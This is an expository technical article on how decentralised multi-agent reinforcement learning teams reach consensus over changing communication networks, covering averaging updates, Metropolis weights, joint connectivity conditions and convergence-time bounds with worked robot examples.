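# Cooperative multi-agent learning over changing communication networks: when joint connectivity is enough

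## Learning agents on a network that changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, from rewards and penalties. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several of these programs, called agents, in one environment, where each agent's actions can affect the others' results. Cooperative agents share a goal, usually to maximize the team's average reward.

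Such a team can learn with or without a central server. In *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025) distinguish federated learning, in which a central server typically collects the agents' parameters, averages them and sends the result back, from decentralised learning, in which agents exchange parameters directly with their peers. A server makes the mathematics easier, but Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* that it may be expensive to set up, that all the traffic runs through it, and that its failure takes down the whole system. Sometimes a central server is not possible. Two low-power radios may only be able to communicate when they are close together, as Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017) note in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in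 Decentralized Optimization*, so there may be no spot from which one machine can reach all the others.

If those machines also move, the links between them form and break. The network may then be disconnected at every moment, and whether the agents can still learn as one team depends on how its separate parts connect over time.

### Robots with short-range radios

A warehouse might use $N$ robots to carry parcels, each with a radio that reaches only a few metres. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) describes a similar setting, in which an agent can communicate with any others inside its broadcast radius, and this set changes as the agents move. Even parked robots can lose a link, for example when a battery runs low and the radius shrinks.

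The usual model of the robots' task is a Markov decision process. At each step the warehouse is in some state $s$ (where the robots and parcels are), each robot picks an action, and the next state follows with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the actions. Robot $i$ then receives a reward, say one point for each parcel it delivers. A robot's policy is its rule for choosing: it gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The value function $V(s)$ is the total future reward to expect from state $s$ under a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its size for some $\gamma$ below one. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Anyone who knew the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued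 action in every state, and Q-learning is a method for estimating that function from experience. (Some authors maximise the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, and some minimise costs. The network plays the same part in each version.)

Actor-critic methods split the learner into two parts. The critic estimates how good the current policy is, using a value function or a Q-function. The actor holds the policy and adjusts its parameters to favour actions that the critic rates above the alternatives. The critic learns faster than the actor, so that the actor works with estimates that have nearly settled.

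None of this yet gives the robots a reason to talk. The reason comes from the goal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, define a networked multi-agent Markov decision process, which adds to the ordinary kind a private reward function for each agent and a communication graph for each step. All agents see the state and everyone's actions, but each sees only its own reward, while the team wants to maximise the average over all of them. A robot on its own can therefore learn what an action is worth to itself and has no way to learn what it is worth to the team. The paper's policy gradient theorem shows how much it is missing. Write $J$ for the team's long-run average reward and $\theta_i$ for the parameters of robot $i$'s policy $\pi_i$. Then

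$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(s,a_i)\; Q(s,a)\big].$$

The first factor is the parameter change that makes the robot's own action $a_i$ more likely, which the robot can compute alone. The second is the Q-function for the team-average reward, which depends on every robot's rewards. So the robots only need the network to estimate this Q-function, and they don't have to send raw rewards or reveal their policies.

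### What the agents can send

Agents most often share value estimates. In *QD-Learning* (2012), by Kar, Moura and Poor, each agent keeps a full table of Q-values and moves it towards its neighbours' tables. These tables grow quickly when the entries are for joint actions. Ten robots with five moves each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state. In their 2018 theorems, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the table with a weighted sum of a few features, $Q(s,a) \approx \omega^\top \phi(s,a)$, and neighbours average the weight vector $\omega$. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to MADDPG, a deep-learning actor-critic method for continuous actions, with agents sharing critic parameters during training.

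Agents can also average their policy parameters, which pulls them towards acting alike, or send whole policies for others to copy. In the scheme of Benjamin and Abate, each agent broadcasts its policy with a score, such as an estimate of the policy's return. Each receiver then chooses between its own policy and those it has received, with higher-scoring policies more likely to be chosen. If it always chooses the policy with the highest score, the scheme is max-consensus. *Finite-time and Asymptotic Convergence of Distributed Averaging and Maximizing Algorithms* (Shi and Johansson, 2012) studies max-consensus alongside averaging. Because copying doesn't blend policies, every policy in circulation is one that some agent learned.

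### The averaging update

For everything except copying, the basic operation is a weighted average. Let $x_j(t)$ be the number that agent $j$ holds at step $t$; if the agents hold vectors or tables, the same rule applies to each entry. Then

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j} a_{ij}(t)\, x_j(t),$$

where $a_{ij}(t)$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s value. It is zero when $j$ cannot reach $i$ at that step. The weights together form the mixing matrix $A(t)$, with one row for each receiver and one column for each sender. The method is older than its use in learning: Xiao, Boyd and Lall (2005), in *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus*, used it to let sensors combine noisy measurements without routing messages across the network.

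The agents' final values depend on the row and column sums of the weight matrix, whose entries are all zero or positive. If every row sums to one, the matrix is row-stochastic. Each new value is then a weighted average of old ones, so the values stay within the range they already span, and once all the agents agree, they continue to agree. If every column sums to one, the matrix is column-stochastic, and the total of all the values stays the same from step to step. Push-sum, a method for one-way links, builds on matrices of this kind. A doubly stochastic matrix has both properties. If the agents reach agreement under such a matrix, they must agree on the plain average of the starting values, because $N$ copies of the common value must add up to the original total. Shi and Johansson note that when only the rows are guaranteed to sum to one, the common value is still a weighted mix of the starting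 values, with weights that do not depend on those values.

A small example shows the difference. Three robots stand in a line, 1–2–3, with the middle one in range of both others. Each estimates the value of clearing a shelf. Robot 1 has earned rewards there and estimates 84; the other two have earned nothing and estimate 0, so the team average is 28. Suppose first that each robot takes the plain average of all the values it can hear, including its own. After one step they hold 42, 28 and 0. The total has dropped from 84 to 70, and with further steps all three converge to 24. This rule is only row-stochastic. It gives the middle robot a weight of 3/7 in the final answer and the end robots 2/7 each because of where they stand.

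Metropolis weights repair this without any central planning. The same three authors introduced them in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*. Let $d_i(t)$ be the number of other agents in range of agent $i$ at step $t$. Then

$$a_{ij}(t) = \frac{1}{1+\max\{d_i(t),\, d_j(t)\}} \ \text{ for neighbours } i \neq j, \qquad a_{ii}(t) = 1 - \sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}(t),$$

and all other weights are zero. Two neighbours give each other the same weight, so the matrix is symmetric, and since its rows sum to one its columns must as well. On the line of three robots each link gets weight 1/3. The first step gives 56, 28 and 0, the total is still 84, and the values converge to 28. Each robot needs to know only its own number of neighbours and theirs, which takes two rounds of communication, as *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) points out. (The formula in Nedić and colleagues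 lacks the "1 +" because they count each agent as a neighbour of itself. The weights are the same.) The catch is that links have to work in both directions.

Two more conditions on the weights recur in the theorems. Each agent must keep some weight on its own value, because otherwise, as Nedić and colleagues observe, two agents could swap values forever and never get closer. The weights in use must also stay above some fixed positive number, since weights that fade to zero could stall the averaging even on a well-connected network. Metropolis weights satisfy both conditions, because every weight on a live link and every agent's weight on its own value is at least $1/N$.

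In a learning system the numbers also keep moving for a reason that has nothing to do with averaging, since each robot goes on collecting rewards. The update then takes a form like

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j} a_{ij}(t)\,\big[x_j(t) + \alpha_t\, g_j(t)\big],$$

where $g_j(t)$ is the correction that agent $j$ computes from its latest private reward and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. Zhang and colleagues use this order, learning first and mixing second; Kar and colleagues apply both corrections at once. Private rewards pull the estimates apart and averaging pulls them together. Both papers shrink the learning steps in such a way that averaging dominates in the long run. Column sums matter here for fairness too: if they are off in the same direction step after step, some robots' rewards count for more than others' and the "team average" is no longer an average. Zhang and colleagues allow random matrices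 whose columns sum to one only in expectation, so the errors must cancel out over many draws.

### Connected over time

The communication graph at step $t$ has the agents as nodes and an edge from one agent to another if the first can send to the second. The graph is connected if a path joins every two agents. For one-way links, the corresponding property is strong connectivity, which requires a path in each direction between every two agents. The union graph over a stretch of steps contains every edge that appears at least once in that stretch.

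Now park robots 1 and 3 at opposite ends of a long hall, out of range of each other, and let robot 2 shuttle between them. At even steps it can talk to robot 1, at odd steps to robot 3. One robot is cut off at every step, so the graph is never connected. The union over any two consecutive steps is the line 1–2–3, which is. With one link at a time, Metropolis weights tell the two robots in contact to meet halfway:

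| After step | Link used | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 84 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 | 1–2 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1 | 2–3 | 42 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 31.5 | 26.25 | 26.25 | 5.25 |

The gap halves at every step and the values converge to 28, the same answer as on the fixed line. The union graph does not show the order of the meetings. If robot 2 had visited robot 3 first, the union graph would be the same, but robot 1's estimate would not have reached robot 3 by the end of two steps. Proofs therefore have to combine several consecutive windows.

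Uniform joint connectivity means there is a fixed window length $B$ such that the union graph over every $B$ consecutive steps is connected (strongly connected if links are one-way). The shuttle satisfies it with $B=2$. With suitable weights, it is enough for agreement. Shi and Johansson define it with windows that may start at any step, while Nedić and colleagues divide time into back-to-back blocks of length $B$. The difference matters little, since any $2B-1$ consecutive steps contain a whole block.

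Infinite joint connectivity drops the time limit and requires only that, from any step onward, the union of all later graphs is connected. Suppose robot 2 stays at each end twice as long as at the last one, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Some stay will eventually exceed any fixed $B$, so no $B$ works, but both links always come back. Since a finite team has only finitely many possible links, the condition means that the links that recur forever are enough to connect everyone. *Reaching a Consensus with Limited Information* (2022) states the condition in nearly this form, for two-way links and Metropolis weights.

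Connectivity in mean, a condition for links that appear at random, requires the average graph to be connected. Suppose a fair coin toss decides at each step which of the two end robots robot 2 can reach. Every draw leaves one end robot without a link, but the average graph has both links at strength one half, so it is connected. Kar and colleagues state the condition using the graph Laplacian $L_t$, the matrix that has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and $-1$ for each link. They require the second-smallest eigenvalue of its expected value to be positive, which holds exactly when the average graph is connected. No fixed window is guaranteed to contain both links, because the coin can land heads any number of times in a row. With probability one, however, both links recur forever, so the run satisfies infinite joint connectivity, and the wait for a given link is two steps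 on average. This relies on the graphs at different steps being independent draws, which Kar and colleagues assume explicitly. Links may still fail together within a step, as radio interference would cause. Independence over time seems a fair model for interference but a poor one for movement, since a robot's position depends heavily on where it was a moment ago.

### Agreement, its value, and the policy

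Connectivity conditions mainly concern whether the agents agree. What value they agree on and whether agreement gives them a good policy are separate questions. The line of robots that settled on 24 instead of 28 did agree, but not on the correct average of their initial beliefs. Even the correct average is only as good as those beliefs. Zhang and colleagues prove that all critics converge to the same estimate of the team's Q-function. That estimate is, in a particular technical sense, the best available within the chosen features, but the policies end up near a local optimum only if its error is small.

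In some tasks, agents should not aim to agree. If all the robots copy the policy that heads for the fullest shelf, they block one another. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) reports experiments with 500 agents in which each agent's reward depends on how the whole population is spread out. The agents passed policies to neighbours in one communication round per update. At every broadcast radius, they did significantly better than agents learning alone. But in the four anti-coordination games, where agents do better by spreading out, those with smaller radii generally outperformed those with larger ones.

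## Agents that are never all connected at once but still agree

In the hall with two parked robots, a third that shuttled between them brought all three to the same estimate, even though at every step one of the three was out of contact. A theorem from 2003 shows that this result doesn't depend on the regular schedule or the small team. Agents that keep averaging will agree under any schedule of links, as long as the links that appear within every window of some fixed length, taken together, connect the whole team.

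### From flocking particles to a theorem

The theorem grew out of a physics simulation that Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. In their model, particles move in a plane at the same speed, each with its own heading. At every step, each particle averages its heading with those of all particles within a fixed radius. The particles ended up moving in the same direction, although they had no leader and their neighbours kept changing. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse set out to explain why in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (2003).

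They first simplified the model by leaving out its random noise and averaging headings as plain numbers, so that 350 and 10 degrees give 180. (Value estimates don't wrap around as angles do, so the second simplification doesn't matter for a learning team.) More importantly, they ignored how the particles' positions determine who is in range of whom, and allowed the communication graph to follow any sequence in a broad class. As a result, the theorem contains nothing specific to particles, and the numbers can also be entries in a Q-table. But the theorem doesn't show whether real particles or robots will keep meeting often enough. Something else has to ensure that, such as a patrol schedule.

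Olshevsky (2010), in *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing*, gives a general version of the theorem. Let the values follow $x(t+1)=A(t)x(t)$ and assume that

1. every row of $A(t)$ sums to one;
2. there is a fixed $\eta>0$ such that each agent's weight on its own value is at least $\eta$, and every other weight is either zero or at least $\eta$;
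3. the graphs satisfy uniform joint connectivity with some window length $B$.

Then for any starting values there is a number $c$ such that every $x_i(t)$ converges to $c$.

Jadbabaie and colleagues proved this for two-way links and for agents that take the plain average of everything they hear, which makes $\eta = 1/N$. Their windows follow one another without gaps and may vary in length up to some limit.

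Without the floor $\eta$, agents can fail to agree even if they are always in contact. Suppose two agents give each other weight 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on. The gap between them is multiplied by 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8 and so on, so about 29% of the original gap never closes. With one-way links, ever longer waits can also prevent agreement. Agents with two-way links agree even if the window length has no limit, as Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues (2005) explain in *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking*.

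Much of this was already known. DeGroot had proposed agreement by repeated averaging, with fixed weights, in 1974. Tsitsiklis proved a version for changing links in a 1984 doctoral thesis on distributed computation, and published it with Bertsekas and Athans in 1986. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Comments on “Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules”*, compare the 1984 result with the 2003 one. The 1984 result is broader in most respects. It covers one-way links, general weights and delayed messages, and it allows an outside input at each update, which is where a learning agent's reward correction would go. Its stated assumptions are stricter in one respect, since they require the union graph to be the same in every window, but the proof never uses that restriction and so proves the 2003 convergence result too. The 2003 paper's main contribution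 seems to have been the simple condition of joint connectivity and a large new audience. Olshevsky credits it with an "explosion of interest" in averaging algorithms.

### Why the values have to meet

The proof follows one agent's starting value as it spreads. Multiplying out the updates gives $x(t)=\Phi\,x(0)$ with $\Phi = A(t-1)\cdots A(1)A(0)$. The entry $\phi_{ij}$ is the weight of agent $j$'s starting value in agent $i$'s value at step $t$. If agent $j$ starts at 1 and all the others start at 0, then $x(t)$ is column $j$ of $\Phi$, so we can find the positive entries of that column by following which agents' values become positive.

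An agent with a positive value stays positive because it always keeps some weight on itself. Let $S$ be the set of agents that are positive at the start of a window, and suppose some agents are outside it. The union graph over the window is connected (strongly, if links are one-way), so at some step a link leads from a member of $S$ to an outsider. The sender is still positive at that step, so the outsider is positive afterwards. Each window therefore adds at least one agent to the set until none are left outside. The set starts with one agent, so it includes all $N$ agents after at most $N-1$ windows. The same holds for every $j$, so the product over $(N-1)B$ steps has only positive entries.

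The count also holds when links appear in an order that lets a value travel only one hop per window, because it requires no more than one.

The next step is to find out how small these entries can be. Each $\phi_{ij}$ is a sum over routes from $j$ to $i$ through time, where a route either waits at an agent or crosses a live link at each step. A route contributes the product of the weights along it. Every weight in use is at least $\eta$ and at least one route exists, so each entry is at least

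$$\delta = \eta^{(N-1)B}.$$

Now let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest values at the start of such a stretch. Every agent's new value is a weighted average of the old ones that gives weight at least $\delta$ to the agent holding $m$. It can therefore be no larger than $(1-\delta)M+\delta m$. By the same reasoning it can be no smaller than $(1-\delta)m+\delta M$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; (1-2\delta)\,(M-m).$$

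As the number of stretches grows, the gap goes to zero. Averaging never raises the largest value or lowers the smallest, so both converge, and they converge to the same number. This number depends on the starting values and, in general, on the schedule of links. The argument slightly sharpens the one in Olshevsky, which uses $N$ windows and obtains the factor $1-\eta^{NB}$.

The last step still works, with $1-\delta$ in place of $1-2\delta$, even if only one column of the product is positive, so it is enough for one agent's value to reach all the others. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove such a theorem for a group with a leader that never changes its heading. If the followers are linked to the leader in every window, directly or through one another, they all end up with the leader's heading. For a learning team this is also a risk, because a robot that stops updating its estimate but keeps sending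 it could pull all the others to that estimate.

Their own proof of the main theorem instead combines a bound on matrix products with a classical theorem of Wolfowitz on infinite products drawn from a finite set of matrices. Because each agent keeps weight on itself, the product of the matrices in a window is at least a positive constant times the sum of those matrices, and the sum contains every link of the union graph. They need a limit on the length of the windows to keep the set of matrices finite, and Wolfowitz's theorem gives no explicit convergence rate.

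A sum of squared deviations takes in the whole team, but it can grow, which is a reason to track the gap between the two extreme agents instead. Suppose one of 21 robots has the value 1 and the rest have 0. The first robot exchanges values with ten others, which hear from nobody else, and each robot takes a plain average of its own value and those it receives. Ten robots now hold 1/2, the first holds 1/11, and ten still hold 0. The gap has fallen from 1 to 1/2, while the sum of squared deviations from the average has risen from 0.95 to 1.27. Choosing a different quadratic measure doesn't help in general. Jadbabaie and colleagues found numerically that no single quadratic measure decreases under all the update matrices for connected graphs on ten agents, and Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *On the Nonexistence of Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Consensus Algorithms*, proved by example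 that none exists for some classes of these algorithms.

### When the columns sum to one as well

With doubly stochastic weights, such as Metropolis weights, squares do work, and they give a much better theory. Let $\bar x$ be the average of the values, which no longer changes, and let $V=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$. Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2007), in *On Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Quantization Effects*, work out how much a single step takes off $V$. With $W=A^\top A$, the loss is

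$$\sum_{i<j} (x_i-x_j)^2\,W_{ij}.$$

No entry of $W$ is negative, so $V$ never rises. If agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s value, then $W_{ij}\ge a_{ii}a_{ij}>0$, so $V$ falls unless the two agents already hold the same value.

A single step may still leave $V$ unchanged, for example if the only link is between two agents that already agree. We therefore measure progress over a whole window. Let $J$ be the averaging matrix, whose entries are all $1/N$, and let $P=A(B-1)\cdots A(0)$ be the product over one window. The norm $\|P-J\|$ is the largest factor by which the window can multiply the team's distance from its average, $\sqrt V$. This norm is less than one whenever the union graph is connected.

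To see why, suppose that $V$ does not fall over the window for some set of starting values that are not all equal. Then no step reduces $V$, so linked agents hold equal values at every step. An agent that averages values equal to its own does not change its value, so every agent keeps its starting value throughout the window. Any two agents linked during the window must therefore have started with equal values. These links connect the whole team, so all the starting values were equal, which contradicts the assumption. Hence $V$ falls for every set of unequal starting values. The norm is the worst case over all such sets scaled to $V=1$, and some set attains it, so the norm is strictly below one.

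Jadbabaie and colleagues gave a similar proof for a symmetric rule in which each agent gives every neighbour the weight $1/g$, where $g$ is larger than $N$. They note that this rule requires every agent to know an upper bound on the size of the team, which Metropolis weights don't require.

A fixed team with Metropolis weights has only finitely many possible graphs, so there are finitely many products of $B$ weight matrices whose graphs have a connected union. The largest norm among these products is the $B$-step contraction factor $\rho<1$. After $k$ windows, the distance from the average is at most $\rho^k$ times its initial value.

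Learning agents need this number because their values keep changing for other reasons. If the reward corrections made during one window add at most $c$ to the disagreement, then from window to window

$$D_{k+1}\le \rho D_k + c,$$

and the disagreement eventually stays close to or below $c/(1-\rho)$. When the learning steps shrink to zero, so does $c$, and the disagreement goes with it.

### Three agents and two alternating links

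The shuttle is small enough to compare the true factors with the bounds. When the three agents started with 84, 0 and 0, the gap halved at every step, so it fell to a quarter in each round of two. That start was a lucky one, however. From (84,84,0) the first meeting is wasted, because agents 1 and 2 already agree. The second gives (84,42,42), so the first round only halves the gap. The product over one round is

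$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\1/4&1/4&1/2\\1/4&1/4&1/2\end{pmatrix},$$

and (84,84,0) is its worst case. The two-step contraction factor is 1/2, both for the gap and for the norm $\|P-J\|$. Even this is cautious over a long run. After one round agents 2 and 3 hold the same value, and every later round cuts the gap to a quarter.

The top right entry of $P$ is zero because agent 3's starting value has not yet reached agent 1. It does so in the second round, and the smallest entry of $P^2$ is 1/4. For these four steps, the general argument with $N=3$, $B=2$ and $\eta=1/2$ guarantees only $\delta=(1/2)^4=1/16$, and so a gap of at most 7/8 of the original, while the gap is in fact at most 1/8 of the original.

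| Basis | Factor for the gap | Steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Actual run from (84,0,0) | 1/2 per step | 7 |
| Two-step contraction factor | 1/2 per 2 steps | 14 |
| Positive entries after $N-1$ windows | 7/8 per 4 steps | 140 |
| Positive entries after $N$ windows (Olshevsky) | 63/64 per 6 steps | 1,758 |

The general bound is so loose because it counts only one route for each value, with the smallest possible weight at every hop. But many routes lead from one agent to another, and their contributions add up.

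### How long agreement takes

The bound's looseness is harmless for three agents. For ten agents with $\eta=1/10$ and $B=5$, however, $\delta$ is $10^{-45}$, and the bound on the time for a hundredfold reduction in disagreement is about $10^{47}$ steps. This proves that the agents agree in the limit, but the bound is too loose to be useful for planning.

Doubly stochastic weights bring the number down to earth. Nedić and colleagues rank the agents by value at the start of a window and look at the gap between each agent and the next one down. The union graph is connected, so at some point in the window a link must cross each of these gaps. Until the first crossing, the agents above a gap mix only with one another and stay above it, and those below stay below. When a link finally crosses, the values at its two ends therefore differ by at least the full width of the gap. Adding up the effects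 shows that $V$ falls by at least $\eta/2$ times the sum of the squared gaps. That sum cannot be tiny, because together the gaps span the whole range of values, and it is always at least $V/N^2$. So every window removes at least the fraction

$$\frac{\eta}{2N^2}$$

of $V$. Reducing $V$ to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its starting value then takes a number of steps of order $(N^2/\eta)\,B\log(1/\epsilon)$. Unlike the earlier proof, this one doesn't follow a value all the way across the network, so it never multiplies a long chain of small weights.

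For the ten agents above, the bound for a hundredfold reduction in their distance from the average is about 92,000 steps. For the three-agent shuttle it is 654, which is worse than the 140 in the table, because the advantage only appears in larger teams. With Metropolis weights, $\eta$ can be as small as $1/N$, so the time is at most of order $N^3B$. Even on a fixed network, plain averaging over two-way links can take time of order $N^3$, as Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*. In these bounds, needing $B$ steps to gather the network's links increases the time only by a factor of $B$.

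In general, the bound for doubly stochastic weights is tight up to constants. Nedić and colleagues show that a ring of agents attains it when each agent gives weight $\eta$ to each of its two neighbours at every $B$-th step and does nothing in between. Their balancing algorithm for two-way links avoids the small $\eta$ by choosing weights differently. Each agent offers a third of the difference to its lowest-valued neighbour and accepts only the largest offer it receives. All weights in use are then at least 1/3, and the time is of order $N^2B$. The algorithm needs some extra messages at each step, and its weights depend on the agents' values.

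When only the rows sum to one, the exponential growth can be real. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show it with two camps of equal size, one starting at 1 and the other at −1, and one envoy in each. At the first step of a window the two envoys hear each other. For the next $B-2$ steps each envoy listens to its own camp, which does not listen back, and each of these steps multiplies what remains of the other camp's influence by $2/N$. Only at the last step does the camp hear its envoy, who by then has almost nothing to report. The gap shrinks over the window by the factor

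$$1-\frac{4}{N+2}\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{B-1}.$$

With ten agents, halving the gap takes about 6,500 steps when $B=5$ and about 41 million when $B=10$. Doubly stochastic weights prevent this slowdown because each agent's column must sum to one. The less weight an agent gives its own old value, the more weight other agents must give that value, so the information it carries isn't lost.

One might expect two-way links to be enough to prevent such schedules. They are not, as Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Degree Fluctuations and the Convergence Time of Consensus Algorithms*, show for agents that take plain averages. If the agents can trade places, so that one with many neighbours now has few later and the other way round, the time can still grow exponentially with $N$. (Cao, Spielman and Morse had found this earlier without publishing it.) If instead each agent has the same number of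 neighbours whenever it has any at all, agreement to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the original gap takes at most

$$B+4N^3B\ln\frac{2N}{\epsilon}$$

steps. In that case the updates preserve a weighted average, in which each agent counts in proportion to its number of neighbours, itself included. These are the weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 that took the line of three robots to 24. A preserved average does for this proof what the plain average does for doubly stochastic weights, and once the neighbour counts change, there is no longer any such quantity to rely on.

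Moving robots constantly change their number of neighbours, so plain averaging has no polynomial bound on its convergence time, even if every radio link works both ways. The schedules that make it exponentially slow are contrived, and robots moving around a warehouse would probably never follow one. Metropolis weights prevent the exponential slowdown even on those schedules, but they require one extra round of messages per step.

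## When the waits between connections grow without limit

The bounds on agreement time for jointly connected teams all contain the window length $B$, so they don't apply when the waits have no upper limit, as when robot 2 keeps doubling its stays at the two ends of the hall. Whether the three robots still agree depends on whether their links work in both directions. *Stability of multiagent systems with time-dependent communication links* (Moreau, 2005) shows that infinite joint connectivity is enough for agreement with two-way links, but that one-way links require a stronger condition.

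### Two-way links

The assumptions are mild. In the linear model of the preprint *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* (Moreau, 2003), each agent gives its own value weight 1 and every value it receives a weight between two fixed positive limits, then divides the weighted sum by the total weight. The resulting weights all stay above some floor $\eta$. The general model doesn't require linear averaging. Roughly, each agent must move to a point strictly between the extremes of its own value and those it receives, unless these are all equal. Max-consensus falls outside the theorem because an agent that copies the largest value moves to an extreme.

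Under these assumptions, agents with two-way links converge to a common value from all initial values if and only if infinite joint connectivity holds. The "only if" part is easy to prove, because two groups that never communicate again can hold different values forever.

For the other direction, there is a short proof for linear averaging in Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2011), *Convergence of type-symmetric and cut-balanced consensus seeking systems (extended version)*. Rescale the values so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0, and let $S$ be the set of agents at or above some level, which starts at 1. As long as no link joins $S$ to the other agents, its members average only with one another and stay at or above the level, however long that lasts. Sooner or later a link does join $S$ to an outsider. At that step each member keeps at least a fraction $\eta$ of its own value. Because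 the link is two-way, the outsider also ends up with at least $\eta$ times the level. So the level falls by a factor $\eta$, but the set gains a member. After at most $N-1$ such steps every agent is at or above $\eta^{N-1}$, and none is above 1, so

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; (1-\eta^{N-1})\times \text{old gap}.$$

This happens again and again, so the gap goes to zero.

The exponent does not contain $B$, so with two-way links, longer waits only add time. In the earlier example of ten agents, two-way links raise the smallest guaranteed weight from $10^{-45}$ to $10^{-9}$. The resulting bound is still about $2\times10^{11}$ steps for a hundredfold reduction, so it is no more useful for planning.

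Growing waits can make agreement much slower, though. If the estimates are 84, 0 and 0 when robot 2 starts its ever longer stays, the gap halves only once per stay, because meeting the same robot again changes nothing. After $T$ steps the gap is between $42/T$ and $84/T$. Reducing it a hundredfold takes 64 steps, compared with 7 for the regular shuttle, and reducing it a millionfold takes 524,288 steps, compared with 20.

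### One-way links

For one-way links, Moreau proves a condition for uniform agreement, meaning that the time the agents need to get within a given distance of one another doesn't depend on when they start. They agree uniformly if and only if there is a fixed window length such that, in the union graph over every window of that length, at least one agent can reach all the others. If no such length exists, then for every $T$ there are $T$ consecutive steps during which two separate groups receive no information from outside their own group. If one group starts those steps at 0 and the other at 1, both still have the same values $T$ steps later.

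This leaves open whether the agents might agree eventually, with no deadline, as they do with two-way links. Three agents are enough to show that they might not. Agents 1 and 2 start at 0 and agent 3 starts at 1. An agent that listens to another moves to the midpoint of their two values, so all the weights are 1/2. In cycle $k=1,2,3,\dots$

1. agent 2 listens to agent 3 for $k+1$ steps;
2. agent 3 listens to agent 2 once;
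3. agent 2 listens to agent 1 for $k+1$ steps;
4. agent 1 listens to agent 2 once.

Let $g\le 1$ be the gap between agents 1 and 3 at the start of the cycle. Agent 2 is somewhere between them, and each time it listens to agent 3 it halves its distance. After $k+1$ steps the distance is at most $g/2^{k+1}$. Agent 3 then moves half of that distance, and the same happens at the other end. In cycle $k$ the two agents therefore move together by at most $g/2^{k+1}$. Over all the cycles this adds up to at most

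$$\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac12,$$

so the gap never falls below 1/2. In fact it levels off at about 0.615:

| After cycle | Steps so far | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.137 | 0.832 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.158 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.168 | 0.802 | 0.634 |
| limit | – | 0.177 | 0.792 | 0.615 |

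Agent 2 never settles and keeps moving between roughly 0.18 and 0.79. Yet all four links recur forever, so the union graph from any step onward is strongly connected.

Agent 2 averages in incoming values too many times before it sends its own to agent 3, so almost nothing of agent 1's value is left in what it sends. In the proof for two-way links, every step that diluted the values in $S$ also added a new member to $S$. Here agent 2 can dilute its value many times before any other agent receives it.

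The waits can grow more slowly than in this example and still prevent agreement. If agent 2 listens $m_k$ times at each end in cycle $k$, the gap stays open exactly when the sum of $2^{-m_k}$ over all cycles is finite. Listening about $2\log_2 k$ times keeps the gap open, because the terms are then about $1/k^2$. If agent 2 listens only about $\log_2 k$ times, the terms are about $1/k$, their sum is infinite, and the agents agree. In *Consensus of Multiagent Systems Under Communication Failure*, Bentaibi, Caravenna and colleagues (2024) construct a four-agent example in continuous time where the length of the $n$-th round also grows logarithmically, like $2\ln n$, and more than half of the starting gap never closes.

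Moreau's own counterexample also has three agents, but it mixes one-way and two-way links. Agent 2 listens to agent 1 for a while, the two exchange values once, and agent 2 then does the same with agent 3. The listening periods get longer each time, and the values of agents 1 and 3 never converge. Without the one-way messages, the remaining two-way exchanges would satisfy infinite joint connectivity and all three agents would agree, so extra communication can prevent agreement. A robot that keeps hearing a broadcast it cannot answer might do better to ignore the repeats.

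### What can replace a fixed window

Proskurnikov and Calafiore (2021) note in *Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* that researchers often took uniform connectivity to be the weakest condition under which one can prove agreement. The proof for two-way links suggests a different kind of condition, because it only needs influence to run both ways between each group and the agents outside it. Whenever an agent in a group listens to an outsider, some outsider must listen to an agent in the group, a condition Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis call cut-balance. The two links don't have to join the same two agents. For example, if agent 2 hears agent 1, agent 3 hears agent 2 and agent 1 hears agent 3, all at the same step, then every link is one-way but cut-balance still holds.

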